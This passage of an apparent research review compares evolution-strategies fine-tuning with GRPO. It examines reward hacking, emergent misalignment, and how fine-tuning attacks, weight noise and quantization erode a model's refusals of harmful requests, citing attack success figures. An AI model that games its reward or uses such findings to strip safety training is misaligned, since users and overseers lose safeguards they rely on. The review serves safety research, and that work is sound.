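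Later comparisons of ES with GRPO haven't settled the matter. Ba and colleagues studied coverage, forgetting and settings, and Hoy and colleagues compared accuracy and changes to the weights. Qiu and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2026 conference poster, with results from the same short-answer experiment. The evidence supports only the conclusion that ES avoided one kind of hack in one experiment where GRPO needed a KL penalty to avoid it.

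### The claim about ethical guardrails

Qiu and colleagues write in their broader impact statement that models tuned with ES are "less likely to lose ethical guardrails present in the base model" because ES is less susceptible to reward hacking. They add that ES may make it easier to train for ethical behaviour, because it is less likely to overfit to particular examples. They expect this to reduce the risk when people without expert knowledge fine-tune models. They did not test any of these claims on harmful requests.

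The KL results only weakly support the claim, because low divergence on arithmetic and the capital of France does little to predict how a model would respond to a request for help with a crime. In the forgetting experiments, ES usually damaged untrained abilities more than GRPO did, which is a reason to expect that it would also damage refusals more.

Reward hacking and loss of refusals are different problems. A model can solve every training task without reward hacking and still become more willing to answer harmful requests, because the training score doesn't measure refusals.

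Qiu and colleagues also argue that ES produces models that tolerate changes to their weights, which should make them harder to attack and less likely to be compromised by later fine-tuning. Lehman and colleagues' humanoid experiment shows this kind of tolerance, but averaging over noisy copies protects only the behaviour that the score measures. An ES run on Countdown favours weights around which Countdown accuracy stays high, whether or not refusals also stay intact. The argument is stronger for a model that ES has trained on refusals.

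The group treats safety as future work. Cognizant named safety alignment as a possible use of ES when it announced the method, but the next steps listed on the poster by Qiu and colleagues don't include a test of refusals.

### How gradient fine-tuning weakens refusals

There is much more evidence on gradient fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that it can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend this. Deliberate attacks need very little data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes models trained with LoRA on ten harmful examples. Attacks on one of them then succeeded more than 70% of the time, and its refusal rate fell below 30%. A much larger model from another family also lost most of its safety training.

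Some harmless-looking data can have a similar effect. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that one set of harmless-looking examples made a model much more likely to give harmful answers, while two other datasets barely changed its behaviour. The paper attributes the damage to examples that comply with instructions the model would have tended to refuse. Supervised training on such examples teaches the model to answer instead of refusing.

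The prompts in tasks such as Countdown contain nothing to refuse, so the score doesn't systematically push the model toward compliance under either ES or GRPO. Only random movement in the weights threatens refusals, and GRPO produces much less of it than ES.

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data, such as flawed code, leads a model to deceive or try to harm people in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that this appears late in training, after the model has learned the task, so stopping early can avoid it. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Similarly, Abdi and colleagues found that most of the damage to general abilities under ES came after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. The causes may differ, but in both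 cases comparing models at the end of a long run would overstate how much damage results from learning the task.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also make a model comply with harmful requests while leaving most of the model's internal representation of safety intact, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes that representation broadly.

### Random changes to the weights

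The closest evidence on what ES might do to refusals comes from adding random noise to a finished model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. They measured the share of requests for which the attack succeeded in three ways. Two used language models that judge the answer, HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3. The third checked only whether the answer began with a typical refusal phrase. General accuracy is the average over 11 ordinary benchmarks:

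| Change to the model | General accuracy | Harmful: HarmBench classifier | Harmful: Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Noise level 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Noise level 1.5 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Noise level 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

Random noise made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, although the noise contained no harmful examples and had no preferred direction. The change was gradual over this range. Rounding the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the number of harmful answers but lowered general accuracy by only 2.5 points. Good results on ordinary benchmarks therefore don't show that refusals are intact. In quantized versions of ES, the model may also have lost some of its refusals before the search begins.

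The results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were less clear. At noise level 2, the share of harmful answers rose from 30.7% to 39.0% when measured with Llama Guard 3 but fell from 29.7% to 24.9% when measured with the HarmBench classifier. A badly damaged model may neither refuse nor give useful answers. When Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of this model to 4 bits, it could barely predict ordinary text. The check for refusal phrases then counted every answer as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier counted none.

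We can only infer whether ES moves a model far enough to have such an effect. The noise levels in the table are on a different scale from the σ used in ES, but the loss of general accuracy allows a rough comparison. Schweighofer and colleagues' 3-billion-weight Qwen model lost an average of 5.2 points on untrained tasks after 500 steps of Countdown training with 30 copies. In the table, noise level 1.5 lowered general accuracy by 5.5 points and raised the share of harmful answers by 5 to 8 points. If the random movement from ES acts like added noise, that ES run could have weakened refusals by a similar amount.

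By the same reasoning, runs that moved the weights less should do little damage. Larger populations and a pull toward the base weights limited forgetting, so they might also protect refusals. But refusals could be more fragile than general abilities, as they were under rounding. The comparison also covers different models and benchmarks, so only a test on ES models can show whether the estimate is right.

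### Forward-pass training on safety examples

Liu and colleagues also come closest to testing a method like ES on refusals. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with gradients for 100 steps on safety examples, which cut the share of harmful answers from 10.7% to 6.7%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. They then ran ten zeroth-order steps like those of MeZO, averaging eight samples in each, to make the refusals less sensitive to later changes in the weights.

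They proved that one such step can reduce this sensitivity if the step is small enough and gradient training has already reached a flat point. The experiment gives only partial support:

| Change made after training | Harmful answers: gradients only | Harmful answers: gradients, then zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Noise level 2 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0% | 6.7% |
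| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% |

The extra steps made no difference under weight noise, the disturbance that most resembles the training method. The improvement after rounding the weights is larger, but still small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, so the improvement would be about seven fewer harmful answers. Ten steps hardly changed the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, went from 9.4069 to 9.4067.

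Liu and colleagues also report that the zeroth-order steps worked better than ten more gradient steps. They didn't use zeroth-order training throughout because they considered it too slow and unstable. Their results suggest that a short zeroth-order stage doesn't harm refusals when the training data is safety examples. This may not apply to a long ES run on mathematics or puzzles, because nothing in its score would correct a loss of refusals.

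### Matching confidence to correctness

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used ES to train models so that their statements about what they know agree better with their actual answers. This matters for safety because users can't tell which answers to check when a model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong ones. Cognizant AI Lab reports that confidence rose for correct answers and fell for incorrect ones in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, so the two confidence distributions overlapped less.

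Suppose a model gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers, and a user accepts only those with at least 80% confidence. If 50 right and 30 wrong answers meet this threshold, 63% of the accepted answers are right. If training reduces the number of accepted wrong answers to 10, that share rises to 83%, although the model still gives 60 right answers in total.

This kind of score also needs protection against reward hacking. If it rewarded only agreement, a model could score well by answering every question wrongly and saying that it didn't know, so the score must also give some credit for correct answers.

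Reporting confidence accurately is only one part of honesty. A model that does this could still mislead a user when there is an incentive to, or help with harmful requests.

### A test that would settle the question

A direct test of refusals would take one model that reliably refuses harmful requests and train separate copies on GSM8K with ES, ES plus a pull toward the base weights, GRPO, and supervised fine-tuning. GSM8K suits this test because several ES studies already use it, and *RefusalGuard* uses it to test whether harmless gradient training weakens safety. Researchers would compare refusals between checkpoints with the same GSM8K accuracy, so that a method couldn't look safer just because it had learned less.

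The test also needs an untrained control, which is the base model with enough random noise added to move its weights as far as the ES model's. If both models lose refusals equally, random movement is the likely cause. If the ES model loses more, learning the task must contribute to the loss.

Each version would answer harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and open questions that can reveal emergent misalignment. Judges would have to read the answers, because a check for refusal phrases counts gibberish as harmful. A rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15% is less than two standard errors with 300 requests, but more than three with 1,000. Each method would also need several training runs, since ES runs with identical settings can damage different abilities.

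Testing for reward hacking requires a separate experiment, with a flawed score and a hidden measure of real quality. Ackermann and colleagues' judge would provide a hack that is probably narrow, and a checking program that accepts a common type of wrong answer would provide a broad one. ES and GRPO would train to the same visible score, with ES run using both greedy decoding and sampled answers. If the neighbourhood argument is right, ES should do better than GRPO on the narrow hack, even with sampled answers, but have little or no advantage on the broad one.

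Researchers could use the same models to check directly whether hacks are narrow. They could add noise of increasing size to hacked and honest models with the same score, and plot how quickly the score falls. Commenters on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* proposed this kind of measurement when discussing the original paper. The check requires only forward passes, and the hacked GRPO models from the short-answer experiment would be enough to start with.
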